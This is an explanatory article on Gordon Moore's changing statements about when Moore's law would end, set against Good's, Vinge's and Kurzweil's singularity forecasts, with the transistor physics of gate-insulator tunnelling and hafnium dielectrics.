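# Gordon Moore on the limits of Moore's law and on the singularity

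## Moore's law and the idea of the singularity

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, an American chemist who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people change the world faster than people can foresee. Writers who popularised the idea relied in part on the steady improvement of computer hardware, of which Moore's law was the best-known example. Moore, who died in 2023, repeatedly said the doubling would have to end, and in 2008 he told the magazine IEEE Spectrum he was sceptical of the singularity.

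### Moore and the integrated circuit

Moore took his doctorate in physical chemistry at the California Institute of Technology in 1954 and joined Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory two years later, according to the Computer History Museum. In 1957 he and seven colleagues quit over what the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) called William Shockley's "manipulative and paranoid behavior", and founded Fairchild. Moore directed its research laboratory from 1959, left to co-found Intel in 1968, and was Intel's chief executive from 1975 to 1987.

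These firms made transistors, the electrical switches from which engineers build digital chips. At first manufacturers sold transistors individually, and customers soldered them together with resistors and other parts. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines the transistors, the other components and the wiring on one piece of silicon. The manufacturer processes a whole disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts it into many chips. One of Fairchild's earliest chips was a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit, and it had four transistors and six resistors.

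Customers did not want early chips, which cost considerably more than the same circuits built from separate parts, so the military was the main buyer. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled an objection that seemed to follow from simple arithmetic. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the transistors on a wafer worked. If a chip needs eight transistors and each has a 20 per cent chance of working, the probability that all eight work is 0.2 to the eighth power, or fewer than three in a million. This calculation assumes that each transistor fails independently of its neighbours. Robert Noyce, another of Fairchild's founders, got round customers' resistance by selling the chip for less than they would pay for the separate parts, which was also less than Fairchild paid to make it.

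### The 1965 article

The trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of semiconductor components, and published his article on 19 April 1965. The article's commercial message was that chips were "going to be the cheap way to make electronics", as Moore (2003) told a conference of circuit engineers in *Keynote Transcript*.

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) bases its argument on the cost of a single component. Suppose a chip costs C to make and carries n components, and that a fraction Y(n) of such chips work. The cost per working component is then C / (n × Y(n)). While n is small, adding components spreads the same C over more of them, so the cost per component falls. As n grows, more chips are faulty, and past a certain size Y(n) drops faster than n rises, so the cost per component climbs again. The cost is lowest at a size in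 between, which Moore put at about 50 components in 1965 and expected to be about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component.

Moore therefore tracked the component count at which chips were cheapest per component, and he found that it had roughly doubled each year. The Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five points on his line, which ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip of about 60 components that Fairchild had in its laboratory in 1965. Six doublings in six years would give 64. Moore extended the line for another ten years. Ten more doublings multiply the count by 2^10, or 1,024, which would take 60 components to 61,440. The article gives 65,000, which is about what one gets by starting from 64.

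The intermediate figures fit slightly less well. The number of components rises from 50 to 1,000 in five years, a twentyfold increase, while five doublings would give a 32-fold increase. Moore never meant the line to be exact. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

The forecast also did not depend on smaller transistors. Moore calculated that, at the tolerances manufacturers already achieved, 500 components would fit along an inch of silicon and a quarter of a million in a square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers were already an inch or more across. The remaining obstacle was yield, which needed engineering effort, and he saw no physical barrier to improving it.

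### Why one year became two

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, compared the line with the chips that companies had actually made and found that they lay close to it. His friend Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, named the line "Moore's law". In a talk at the 1975 International Electron Devices Meeting, Moore attributed somewhat more than half of the progress to larger chips and smaller components. He credited the rest to "device and circuit cleverness", by which he meant removing unused space from the layout, for instance by eliminating the structures that isolated components from each other.

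That last source was nearly exhausted. Intel was developing a type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, in which the active areas were as close together as possible, leaving no wasted space to eliminate. Moore rounded the contribution of cleverness to half of the growth and removed it from his projection. A thousandfold increase over a decade is about 32 × 32, with one factor of 32 coming from larger chips and finer dimensions and the other from cleverness. Without cleverness, the increase over a decade is only 32-fold, which is five doublings, or one every two years.

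Moore had seen several generations of the new memory chips in Intel's laboratory and expected them to keep the yearly doubling going for about five more years before it slowed. But the chips turned out to be very sensitive to radiation, which erased stored bits. Intel dropped them after one product, and the slower rate began immediately.

The revision matters for the later argument about limits because, from 1975 onwards, the law depended on making chips bigger and components smaller, and the size of atoms limits how small components can get.

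### The eighteen months

The eighteen-month doubling period that many people associate with Moore's law came from Dave House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel. "I never said 18 months", Moore told an audience in 2003; "I said one year and two years." House was estimating processor performance, which rose somewhat faster than the number of components. Moore thought House's estimate was fairly close. According to Intel's data, performance grew by about 50 per cent a year from the first microprocessor in 1971 to 2003, doubling about every 20 months.

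Small differences in the interval become large ones when they compound:

| Doubling time | What doubles | Whose figure | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Components per chip | Moore, 1965 | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | Processor performance | House | about 100-fold |
| about 20 months | Performance of Intel processors, 1971 to 2003 | Moore, 2003 | about 60-fold |
| 24 months | Components per chip | Moore, on his 1975 talk | 32-fold |

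House's version appeared in the literature on machine intelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman artificial intelligence could be expected within the first third of the twenty-first century. An early version of the paper (Bostrom 1997) gave Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, which gets both the interval and the quantity wrong.

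### Three claims under one name

The confusion over eighteen months is part of a wider confusion about what "Moore's law" means. People use the name for at least three claims: that chips hold more components each year or two, that computers become faster at a similar rate, and that technology in general improves exponentially. Only the first of these is the claim Moore made, but he saw people apply the name first to almost anything in the semiconductor business that plots as a straight line on logarithmic paper, and then, as he wrote, to "nearly any exponential change in technology".

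The number of components on a chip and the speed of computers rose together for a long time because smaller transistors are faster and more of them fit on a chip. Moore pointed out in 1965 that shrinking a circuit's dimensions lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. But a memory chip with twice the components stores twice as much and is not necessarily faster, and a processor's speed depends on its design and clock speed (the number of basic cycles it runs each second) as well as its number of transistors.

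The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who became the best-known advocate of the singularity, combined the two claims by multiplying them. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that every 24 months chips hold twice as many transistors and also run twice as fast, because electrons have less distance to travel, so computing power quadruples, which is equivalent to doubling every year. Moore's plot of Intel processors shows much slower growth, about 50 per cent a year, although Kurzweil may have meant the total capacity of a chip rather than the performance of one processor.

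The third claim does not follow from the other two. Component counts could level off while computers kept improving by other means, and the counts could keep doubling even if medicine or transport hardly changed. Anyone who cites Moore for or against the singularity has to say which of the three claims they are discussing.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on the singularity

The idea of machines that surpass human intelligence is older than Moore's article. The British statistician Irving John Good presented it in talks in 1962 and 1963 and had finished a first draft of his paper by April 1963, according to a footnote of his quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The paper came out in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could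 design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

This argument does not depend on a hardware trend. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) saw ignorance of how the brain works as the obstacle, and he devoted most of his effort to a theory of how it works. He expected the first machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he supposed that computers might come to pulse a million times faster than the brain, but he concluded from this only that the machine would probably have to do a great many things in parallel. His argument requires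 a machine that is good enough at design but does not establish when one will arrive, and the date he offered was a guess that proved wrong.

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, tied the word to machine intelligence in a short magazine piece of January 1983, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and later at length in a paper for a NASA symposium. That paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), defines the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence would cause it by creating further intelligence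 on ever shorter timescales. Vinge quoted Good's passage as the essence of this runaway. The philosopher David Chalmers treats the two ideas as one in *The Singularity*, noting that people now often call the intelligence explosion by that name.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that the first three depend in large part on better hardware, and that hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. "Based largely on this trend", he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

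Estimates that Vinge reported from a 1992 workshop on thinking machines show how much the singularity depends on the trend continuing. A minority there thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, and another minority suspected a factor of as much as ten billion. If doubling continues at the 20-month pace of Intel's processors, a thousandfold gap would close in about 17 years (ten doublings) and a ten-billionfold gap in about 55 (about 33 doublings). Vinge wrote that if the larger figure was right, the singularity might never come, and hardware curves would begin to flatten early in the 21st century because engineers could not automate the design of such complicated machines.

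Vinge returned to the question in two 2005 talks. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he built three of his four scenarios on what might happen to Moore's law. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he considered a world in which hardware keeps improving but the singularity does not arrive, because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount of usefulness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in usefulness.

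Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described the singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. People would merge with their machines. Growth rates would stay finite, though they would seem infinite to someone with an unaided brain. He expected supercomputers to have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020, with adequate software models following by the mid-2020s.

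Kurzweil bases the timetable on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that information technologies improve exponentially across successive technologies. In a 2001 essay, he reasoned that each stage of a technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts money and people, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any particular method eventually exhausts its potential, he argued, but another then takes over and the growth continues. As evidence, he plotted the computing speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors had each sustained this growth for a while before integrated circuits did.

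Kurzweil relied more heavily on hardware than Vinge did, but he did not need Moore's law to last. He expected it to end by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He needed a sixth method of computing to be ready in time to replace the fifth, and he expected one because the four earlier transitions had succeeded.

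## What Moore said about the end of Moore's law

Around the fortieth anniversary of his 1965 article, people asked Moore "at least a hundred times" in a single year when the doubling would end, according to his chapter for the occasion. He had been answering the question since the 1990s and was still answering it in 2015, aged 86. In many of his answers, he counted in generations. A generation is one step in chip manufacturing, which traditionally shrinks lengths to about 0.7 of their former size. Each transistor then takes about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so density doubles. A generation lasted about three years in the 1990s and about two by 2005.

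The table lists his main statements. The kind of source matters because transcripts keep his hedges, while news reports often dropped them.

| Date | Occasion | Time left | Reason given | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1997 | Magazine interview | No date; "a long way" to go | Materials consist of atoms | Edited interview |
| 30 September 1997 | Intel Developer Forum | Probably five more generations | An insulating layer in the transistor is only several molecules thick | Transcript |
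| 9 July 2002 | Telephone interview after a White House ceremony | No date; the doubling "will slow down" | Materials consist of atoms | Press report |
| 10 February 2003 | Keynote at a chip conference | Another decade "probably straightforward" | No physical quantity grows exponentially forever | Transcript |
| 9 March 2005 | Meeting with reporters | No date; doubling may slow to every three or four years | Materials consist of atoms | Press report |
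| April 2005 | Fortieth-anniversary interviews | 10 to 20 years | Transistors are approaching the size of atoms | Edited interview, press reports |
| 29 September 2005 | Museum conversation with Carver Mead | Six to eight years visible, perhaps more | The insulating layer is about three molecules thick | Transcript |
| 18 September 2007 | Intel Developer Forum | A decade to a decade and a half | The speed of light and the atomic nature of matter | Transcript |
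| March 2008 | Magazine interview | Two or three generations | The atomic limit is very close | Edited interview |
| April 2015 | Magazine interview | "The next decade or so" | The speed of light and the atomic nature of matter | Edited interview |
| 11 May 2015 | Fiftieth-anniversary event | No date | No exponential goes on forever | Press report |

### How far ahead Moore could see

Chip makers print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and lines much finer than the light's wavelength are hard to print. In the mid-1990s this worried Moore at least as much as the limit set by the size of atoms. *More on Moore* (2005) quotes his 1995 comments on lines narrower than 0.2 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Printing them would take radiation that almost every material absorbs, and he called the problems of focus, surface flatness and light-sensitive coatings "formidable".

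He sounded more relaxed two years later in *Gordon E. Moore*, Gibbs's interview with him for Scientific American. Asked whether the obstacles were getting harder to remove, Moore answered that the industry had gone almost 40 years without meeting a barrier that really stopped progress. "Eventually, we may run out of gas", he added, because of the atomic nature of matter. He said light would probably work for making lines as narrow as 0.13 micron. After that, the industry had "three equally unattractive alternatives, maybe four", including X-rays and electron beams. He could not say when rising power consumption would become a limit, but he thought trouble was a long way off.

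At the Intel Developer Forum that month, Moore said the industry would go through "probably five more generations" before it met fundamental limits. At three years per generation, that meant about 2012. He also passed on an estimate by Jerry Parker, who ran Intel's technology and manufacturing, that the company would reach its limit in 2017. Moore, then 68, said this was "well beyond my shift".

In 2002 Moore gave no date for the end of Moore's law. "The doubling will slow down", he told a reporter by telephone after receiving the Presidential Medal of Freedom, America's highest civilian award. The interview took place on Tuesday 9 July. UPI (2002) reported that the ceremony was on a Tuesday, and Bush's *Remarks on Presenting the Presidential Medal of Freedom* (2002) are dated 9 July.

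Moore's keynote at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2003 best shows how he estimated the time left. He said engineers could keep shrinking the conventional transistor until its features were about 30 nanometres long (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micron). He expected this to take "ten, plus or minus two years", which matches four generations at two to three years each. He was unsure that conventional transistors would work below 30 nanometres, although a design with the control electrode wrapped around three sides of the silicon looked realistic to him. The decade he called "probably straightforward" was therefore the period for which he already knew how transistors could be made smaller, and he expected some kind of progress to continue after it.

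The press coverage of the keynote was fairly accurate. Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, reported that the law would last at least ten more years but would take a lot of work. The line that people remembered has several versions. In the transcript Moore says that no exponential is forever and tells the assembled engineers, "Your job is delaying forever." *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay 'Forever'* has him saying that "we can certainly delay 'forever'". The title of his conference paper, which Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50* lists, is closer to the second version: *No Exponential Is Forever: but 'Forever' Can Be Delayed!*

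### The law "dead" in 2005

Moore gave several interviews for the fortieth anniversary of Moore's law, beginning with a meeting with reporters on 9 March 2005. He said that the doubling might slow to once every three or four years, but also that the industry had always got past its barriers before. In *The first 40 years of Moore's Law* (2005), a set of his answers to reporters that spring, he recalled expecting lines to stop shrinking at one micron, and then at a quarter of a micron. Chip makers had since gone below a tenth of a micron, and he did not see the shrinking stopping, "short term anyhow".

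In April he gave a longer estimate, telling the trade publication Engineer Live that the next two or three generations were likely to go ahead and that the industry had 10 to 20 years before it reached a fundamental limit. Two or three generations take only four to nine years, so that figure must be how far ahead Moore could see how engineers would keep shrinking transistors, while the 10 to 20 years was his guess at when the size of atoms would make further shrinking impossible.

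One news site nevertheless opened its report of his anniversary remarks by declaring that Moore's law was dead, according to its inventor, although he had predicted that transistors would reach a size limit in 10 to 20 years. The site wrote in its next sentence that the trend "will eventually end", and the quotations further down included the same estimate.

Other sites repeated the claim. HotHardware's *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* took it literally and gave a cause that Moore had not, which was that transistors become unstable at high frequencies. The site said manufacturers were therefore putting more processor cores on each chip and running them more slowly. But more cores mean more transistors, so the site had confused Moore's law with the growth of clock speed.

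A smaller mistake is that Engineer Live's version of the interview quotes Moore as promising future designers "literally millions" of transistors on a chip, where the news report has billions. Millions cannot be right, because Intel's Pentium II already had 7.5 million transistors in 1997 and Moore had spoken of billions in his 2003 keynote.

Moore's own chapter for the anniversary reads quite differently from the headline. In it he asked when it was all going to end and answered, "Not very soon." He wrote that Intel's researchers could now show him how they would manage the next four generations, further ahead than anyone had been able to see before. He could not yet tell where the growth would stop, though he added that he could see only about ten years ahead. Because Moore wrote the chapter himself, it is better evidence of his view than any of the press reports.

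On 29 September Moore talked with Carver Mead, who had named the law, at the Computer History Museum in California. Microprocessor Report (2005) recorded and transcribed the conversation. Asked how many years the law had left, Moore said he always gave the same answer, that he could never see more than about three generations ahead. He said engineers could still see three or four, and a generation now took a couple of years, so he could see six to eight years ahead. "Probably push beyond that, I don't know", he added.

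In September Moore was again describing how far ahead he could see, so the lower figure does not mean that he had cut his April forecast by more than half in five months. Part of the drop since 2003 comes from the faster pace of manufacturing. At the old pace of three years per generation, three or four generations would have taken nine to twelve years. When generations are shorter, engineers who can see the same number of generations ahead are seeing fewer years ahead.

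Earlier in the conversation, Moore had told Mead that a barrier always seemed to be about three generations away. Mead pointed out that it always seemed to be that far away, and Moore agreed.

### "Never quite predicted the end"

Sources differ on the date of Moore's appearance at the 2007 Intel Developer Forum. The pages of the transcript, Intel (2007), are dated 8.18.07, which would be 18 August. But Fortt (2007), in *Live*, covered the interview as it happened on 18 September, and other press reports followed within days.

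Intel executive Pat Gelsinger brought Moore on stage and teased him for having predicted the end of Moore's law "many, many years ago". Moore agreed that he had. When Gelsinger said Intel had not listened, Moore replied that this was not unusual and happened at home all the time.

Later, when an online questioner asked whether the law had an end, Moore said that it did. He said the fundamental limits had been two or three generations away for about as long as he could remember, and engineers had so far got around them. But he thought that "in another decade, decade and a half or something" they would hit something "fairly fundamental".

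The reports were more definite than Moore. TechCentral.ie's *Moore gives his law 10-15 years* (2007) left "or something" and "fairly" out of its quotation and stated that physical limits would prevent further shrinking within 10 to 15 years. eWeek's *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing* kept a "perhaps". CDRinfo's *Moore Muses on End of His Own Law* (2007) emphasised the earliest date, "perhaps as soon as 10 years from now", but noted that many people, including Moore, had predicted the law's end numerous times before.

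Six months later, Moore gave Physics Today (2008) an estimate that sounds more urgent. He said the industry was now very close to the atomic limit and that within two or three generations of shrinking it would meet fundamental problems it could not easily get around. At two years a generation, that meant 2012 to 2014.

In *The Law That's Not a Law* (2015), an interview for IEEE Spectrum at Moore's home in Hawaii, Courtland told Moore that he had predicted the end of Moore's law several times. "I have never quite predicted the end of it", he answered. He said he had only said that he could never see past the next couple of generations, after which there seemed to be some kind of wall, and that the walls kept receding.

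This fairly describes what he said in 1997, 2003 and September 2005. It fits his remarks in April 2005 and September 2007 less well, because he then estimated how many years away a fundamental limit was. It does not fit the rest of the 2015 interview either, since a few answers later he told Courtland that he saw Moore's law "dying here in the next decade or so", and that this was not surprising.

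Gelsinger was not the only person who remembered Moore predicting the law's end. In *Betting on the Future of Moore's Law* (2024), published by STVP, a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, a speaker who had dealt with Moore at Intel for 35 years recalls asking him about the law every year and being told each time that it would die soon. Moore may well have said so in private, and most of those years fall before 1997. In public he was more careful, and phrases such as "another decade is probably straightforward" and "not very soon" do not suggest that he expected the law to end shortly.

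Moore also did not keep postponing his dates for the physical limit. His April 2005 estimate points to a limit between 2015 and 2025, his September 2007 estimate to one between 2017 and 2022, and his 2015 remark to one by about 2025. Parker's date of 2017, which Moore quoted in 1997, falls within all three ranges. The date in the Physics Today interview is the exception, but there Moore spoke of problems that would be hard to get around and did not say that shrinking would stop by then. He could see only two or three generations ahead, so the furthest point he could foresee did move later over time.

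A month after the IEEE Spectrum interview appeared, Moore declined to give any date for the end of Moore's law. The columnist Thomas Friedman interviewed him at the anniversary event in San Francisco, which Lashinsky (2015) reported on in *Intel celebrates Moore's Law… with Gordon Moore*. In Friedman's column, reprinted in The Daily Astorian as *Moore's law turns 50*, Moore says the lesson of a successful prediction is to "avoid making another one".

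### Exponentials, atoms and a gradual end

Moore's reasoning behind these answers hardly changed. It started from a general point about exponential growth. "Any physical quantity that's growing exponentially predicts a disaster", he said in 2007. He liked to make the point with absurd examples. In 2003 he told the chip conference that he had once extended the curves for the industry's revenue and for world economic output, and that they crossed in 2017, when semiconductors would have taken over the entire economy. In 1975 he had extended the growth in wafer size and arrived at a wafer 57 inches across by 2000, when the real ones were heading for 12.

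Such examples show that the growth must stop at some point, but not when. To estimate a date, Moore needed a specific obstacle, and from 1997 onwards he used the fact that matter is made of atoms. In 2007 and 2015 he recounted that someone in Silicon Valley had asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about the limits of microelectronics, and that Hawking had named the speed of light and the atomic nature of matter. Moore agreed and usually emphasized atoms, because some layers in a transistor were already only a few molecules thick.

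Moore expected growth in the number of components on a chip to slow before it stopped. "None of these things is an abrupt wall", he said in 2003; progress would "degrade rather gracefully". When someone at the conference asked about the law's future, he pointed out that he had changed its slope in 1975 "and nobody cared". In 2015 he compared chips to any other technology, which "eventually saturates out". The "end of Moore's law" can therefore mean either that growth slows or that it stops. If the doubling time goes from two years to four, the law in its 1975 form has ended, but chips still gain components.

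Moore suggested in March and April 2005 that manufacturers could still make chips larger once transistors could shrink no further. He had explained the drawback to Gibbs in 1997: chip makers had sold finished silicon for about a billion dollars an acre throughout his career, so a chip of twice the area costs roughly twice as much, and customers will pay only so much for one chip. Larger chips hold more components but don't make each one much cheaper, and cheap components had been the point of his 1965 article.

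Moore also said in 2003 that even if manufacturers could squeeze nothing more onto a chip, they would be putting "literally billions" of transistors on it, which would give circuit designers phenomenal flexibility. He made the same point in April 2005 and in 2015. This concerns what people can do with a fixed number of transistors, so it holds even if Moore's law in the strict sense is over.

Moore also consistently doubted that money would run out before chipmakers reached technical limits. In 1997 a new factory could cost more than $2.5 billion, which he called absurd, but he did not think a shortage of capital would impose a limit. Courtland asked him in 2015 whether a law that began with falling costs would end for economic reasons. Moore expected "a technological demise rather than an economic one", and thought manufacturers would keep cutting costs for quite a while after they could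 no longer make anything smaller. He conceded in the same interview that many companies had already found the next generation too expensive, and that only a few still invested in the most advanced factories.

### Doubts about successors to silicon

Another way to keep computers improving would be to replace the silicon chip, as Kurzweil's timetable required. Moore was sceptical of every candidate that interviewers put to him. When someone at the 2003 conference asked about computing with light and with DNA, he replied that the alternatives he had seen usually suited only a fairly specific kind of problem. He said quantum computing, which uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales, was "a very long way from being a practical way to compute anything", and he would be surprised if it ever got there.

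His reason was the size of silicon's lead. The semiconductor industry had spent well over $100 billion on research and development, and a newcomer would have to match the result "sort of in one step", because customers would not buy something worse while it caught up. That figure is, if anything, low, since Moore had told Gibbs in 1997 that the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year, or $120 billion to $180 billion over the following six years alone. By March 2005 he spoke of a couple of hundred billion.

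That month the leading candidate was the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms from which researchers had already built single transistors. *Moore says nanoelectronics face tough challenges* (2005) sums up his view that silicon would be hard to replace. He accepted that such methods could produce a very small, fast transistor. "But can you connect a billion of them together?" he asked reporters. He thought nanotubes might replace the metal wiring between transistors in silicon chips.

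He also questioned whether nanotechnology was a rival to silicon chips. He told Engineer Live that the word commonly refers to structures smaller than 100 nanometres, which chips already had. Building devices up atom by atom was a different approach, and he saw more sign of chip-making methods spreading into other fields, such as gene analysis and airbag sensors, than of other fields displacing chips.

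In 2003 Moore described a case from his own career in which a new technology displaced an established one. When Intel began, computers stored data in magnetic cores, small rings of magnetic material. Specialists in magnetics used to invite him to their conferences to see the competition "and kind of laugh". Semiconductor memory eventually beat cores on both cost and performance. Moore told the story to show how hard this had been, even against an industry without a large investment behind it. But it also shows that replacement is possible, so his argument allows for a successor to silicon, though one that would be expensive and slow to arrive.

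This argument has less force against new materials that manufacturers add to silicon chips one at a time, since these build on the accumulated research instead of having to match it. In 2015 Moore gave Courtland a milder version of the same view. He called graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, "very interesting", but said he was no longer close enough to the field to predict whether it would succeed. He said several billion transistors on a silicon chip would be "hard to beat".

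## Why atoms limit the shrinking of transistors

When Moore argued that the doubling must end because of atoms, he usually gave the example of the gate insulator, the thin layer between a transistor's control electrode and the silicon channel beneath it. This layer came within a few molecules of its limit while the rest of the transistor was still many atoms across.

### How a transistor switches

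A voltage on a transistor's gate turns the current between two other terminals, the source and the drain, on or off. Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007) explain in *The High-k Solution* how this works in the chips they built at Intel. In the more common textbook type, manufacturers add an element such as arsenic to the source and drain to supply spare electrons. They add boron to the channel between the two, which leaves "holes", places where an electron is missing. With no voltage on the gate, almost no current crosses the channel.

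A positive voltage on the gate creates an electric field that passes through the insulator into the channel. The field pushes the holes away and draws electrons in, until the electrons form a continuous path from source to drain and current flows. A second type of transistor works the opposite way. Chips pair the two types so that a circuit draws power mainly while it is switching.

The insulator therefore has to block current but let the field through. The charge a given voltage draws into each unit of channel area is proportional to k / t, where t is the insulator's thickness and k is its dielectric constant, a measure of how well the material concentrates an electric field. Halving the thickness doubles the charge. Engineers also needed thinner insulators as they shortened the channel, because the drain's field reaches under the gate in a short channel, and a gate too far from the channel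 cannot turn the current off properly.

For decades the insulator was silicon dioxide, which forms when silicon reacts with oxygen. Its thickness fell from about 100 nanometres to 1.2, which surprised Moore more than the shrinking of line widths did. He told the 2003 chip conference that, around the time he co-founded Intel, he had roughly calculated that layers thinner than about 100 nanometres would be too uneven to work well. This was the first limit he derived from the fact that matter is made of atoms, and it was too high by a factor of about 80. He had assumed that atoms would land at random, leaving gaps and bumps in a thin layer, but the reaction between silicon and oxygen builds an even layer.

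### Tunnelling through the insulator

The later limit is harder to avoid because it comes from quantum mechanics. An electron behaves as a wave that gives the probability of finding it in each place. The wave fades inside the insulator but doesn't stop at its surface. If the insulator is thin enough, part of the wave extends beyond the far side. Through an effect called tunnelling, an electron from the gate then sometimes appears there, even though it doesn't have enough energy to get over the barrier.

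The probability of tunnelling falls roughly as e^(−d/a), where d is the barrier's thickness and a is a length that depends on the barrier's height and the electron's effective mass. For silicon dioxide, a is a little under 0.1 nanometres, so removing 0.2 nanometres makes tunnelling about ten times as likely. Removing 0.4 nanometres, less than the width of two silicon atoms, makes it about a hundred times as likely.

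Bohr and colleagues write that electrons began to leak through the insulator in chips made in 2001, and that the leakage was about 100 times as great in processors made two years later. It wasted power and heated laptops. The engineers stopped thinning the insulator at 1.2 nanometres and kept that thickness for the next generation of chips.

In Intel's transcript of the 2007 event, Moore said the insulator had been down to five molecular layers before Intel changed the material, and "you clearly can't go below one". If each generation multiplies the thickness by 0.7, five layers shrink to 1.20 after four generations and 0.84 after five. Five generations take ten years at two years each, or fifteen at three, which is the same range as the "decade, decade and a half" he gave moments later. Moore did not show this calculation, so the match may be a coincidence.

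Two years earlier, he had given a different count when an audience member at the Computer History Museum asked how long the law would last. He said that the insulator in the most advanced transistors was "only about three molecular layers thick", according to Microprocessor Report. Starting from three layers, the next four generations would have 2.1, 1.47, 1.03 and 0.72, so the thickness falls below one layer in the fourth generation, after eight years.

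The insulator had not grown thicker in between. In 2003 Intel described 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide as five atomic layers, which agrees with a silicon atom's diameter of 0.26 nanometres (1.2 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 4.6). A molecule of silicon dioxide has three atoms and takes up more room. The material's density implies that each molecule fills a cube about 0.36 nanometres across, so 1.2 nanometres is a little over three molecules thick. Moore's "three molecular layers" and Intel's "five atomic layers" are therefore the same thickness, and in 2007 Moore probably said molecules when he meant atoms.

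Leakage becomes intolerable well before only one layer is left, so neither count gives the real limit. Moore knew this, and added in 2007 that "you really can't go below five". By that standard, silicon dioxide was already as thin as it could get.

### How hafnium evaded the limit

Since the charge in the channel depends on k / t, engineers can keep it constant by raising k and t together. Tunnelling depends on the actual thickness, so a thicker layer of a material with a higher k gives the gate the same control with less leakage. Engineers compare materials by equivalent thickness, the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same electrical effect:

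equivalent thickness = actual thickness × 3.9 ÷ k

The 3.9 is silicon dioxide's dielectric constant. Chip makers kept their recipes secret, but Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* reports an estimate that the new hafnium-based insulator had a constant six to eight times as high, or about 23 to 31. At those values, a layer 3 nanometres thick is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.5 nanometres of silicon dioxide, which is not much more than the thickness of one molecule. A layer equivalent to the old 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide could be 7 to nearly 10 nanometres thick.

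Moore described this solution before Intel sold chips that used it. In his 2003 keynote he showed an experimental structure with a thicker insulator, about 50 per cent more capacitance (the charge stored per volt) and a hundredth of the leakage. In 2005 he supposed that new materials would take the insulator from three layers back up to ten. The version Intel put into production in 2007 cut gate leakage by more than a factor of ten.

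Replacing the insulator took about a decade. Intel and other companies began looking for a new material in the mid-1990s. In the first two years of testing, every candidate worked poorly, because slightly uneven surfaces trapped charge and the test devices behaved differently each time. Bohr and colleagues solved this by building up the insulator one layer of atoms at a time. The next transistors were slow and needed too much voltage to turn on. The movable charges that give the material its high dielectric constant also vibrate, and the vibrations knocked electrons in the channel off course. Replacing the silicon gate with metal, which holds hundreds of times more electrons, screened out the vibrations.

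Hafnium postponed the limit by a fixed amount. If a new material has six to eight times the dielectric constant of the old one, engineers can multiply the equivalent thickness by 0.7 five or six times before the physical layer is as thin as the old one was. At two years per generation, that takes 10 to 12 years. After that, they need a material with a still higher constant or a different shape of transistor.

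The insulator also might not have ended Moore's law in the strict sense. Bohr and colleagues write that they could have shrunk transistors to the next generation's size without the new material. Those transistors would have worked little better than their predecessors and used more power, but more of them would still have fitted on a chip. A limit on insulator thickness directly reduces what manufacturers gain from shrinking a transistor, but only indirectly limits how many transistors they can make.

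### The same calculation for line width

The number of components on a chip depends more directly on the width of the lines that manufacturers can print. In 2005 the most advanced chips belonged to the 65-nanometre generation. Silicon atoms sit in a regular crystal whose pattern repeats every 0.54 nanometres, and no silicon structure can be narrower than that and still be a crystal. The number of generations n needed to get there satisfies

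65 × 0.7^n = 0.54

which gives n = ln(65 ÷ 0.54) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 13.4. At two years each, that is about 27 years, so the line width would reach the crystal's spacing near 2032.

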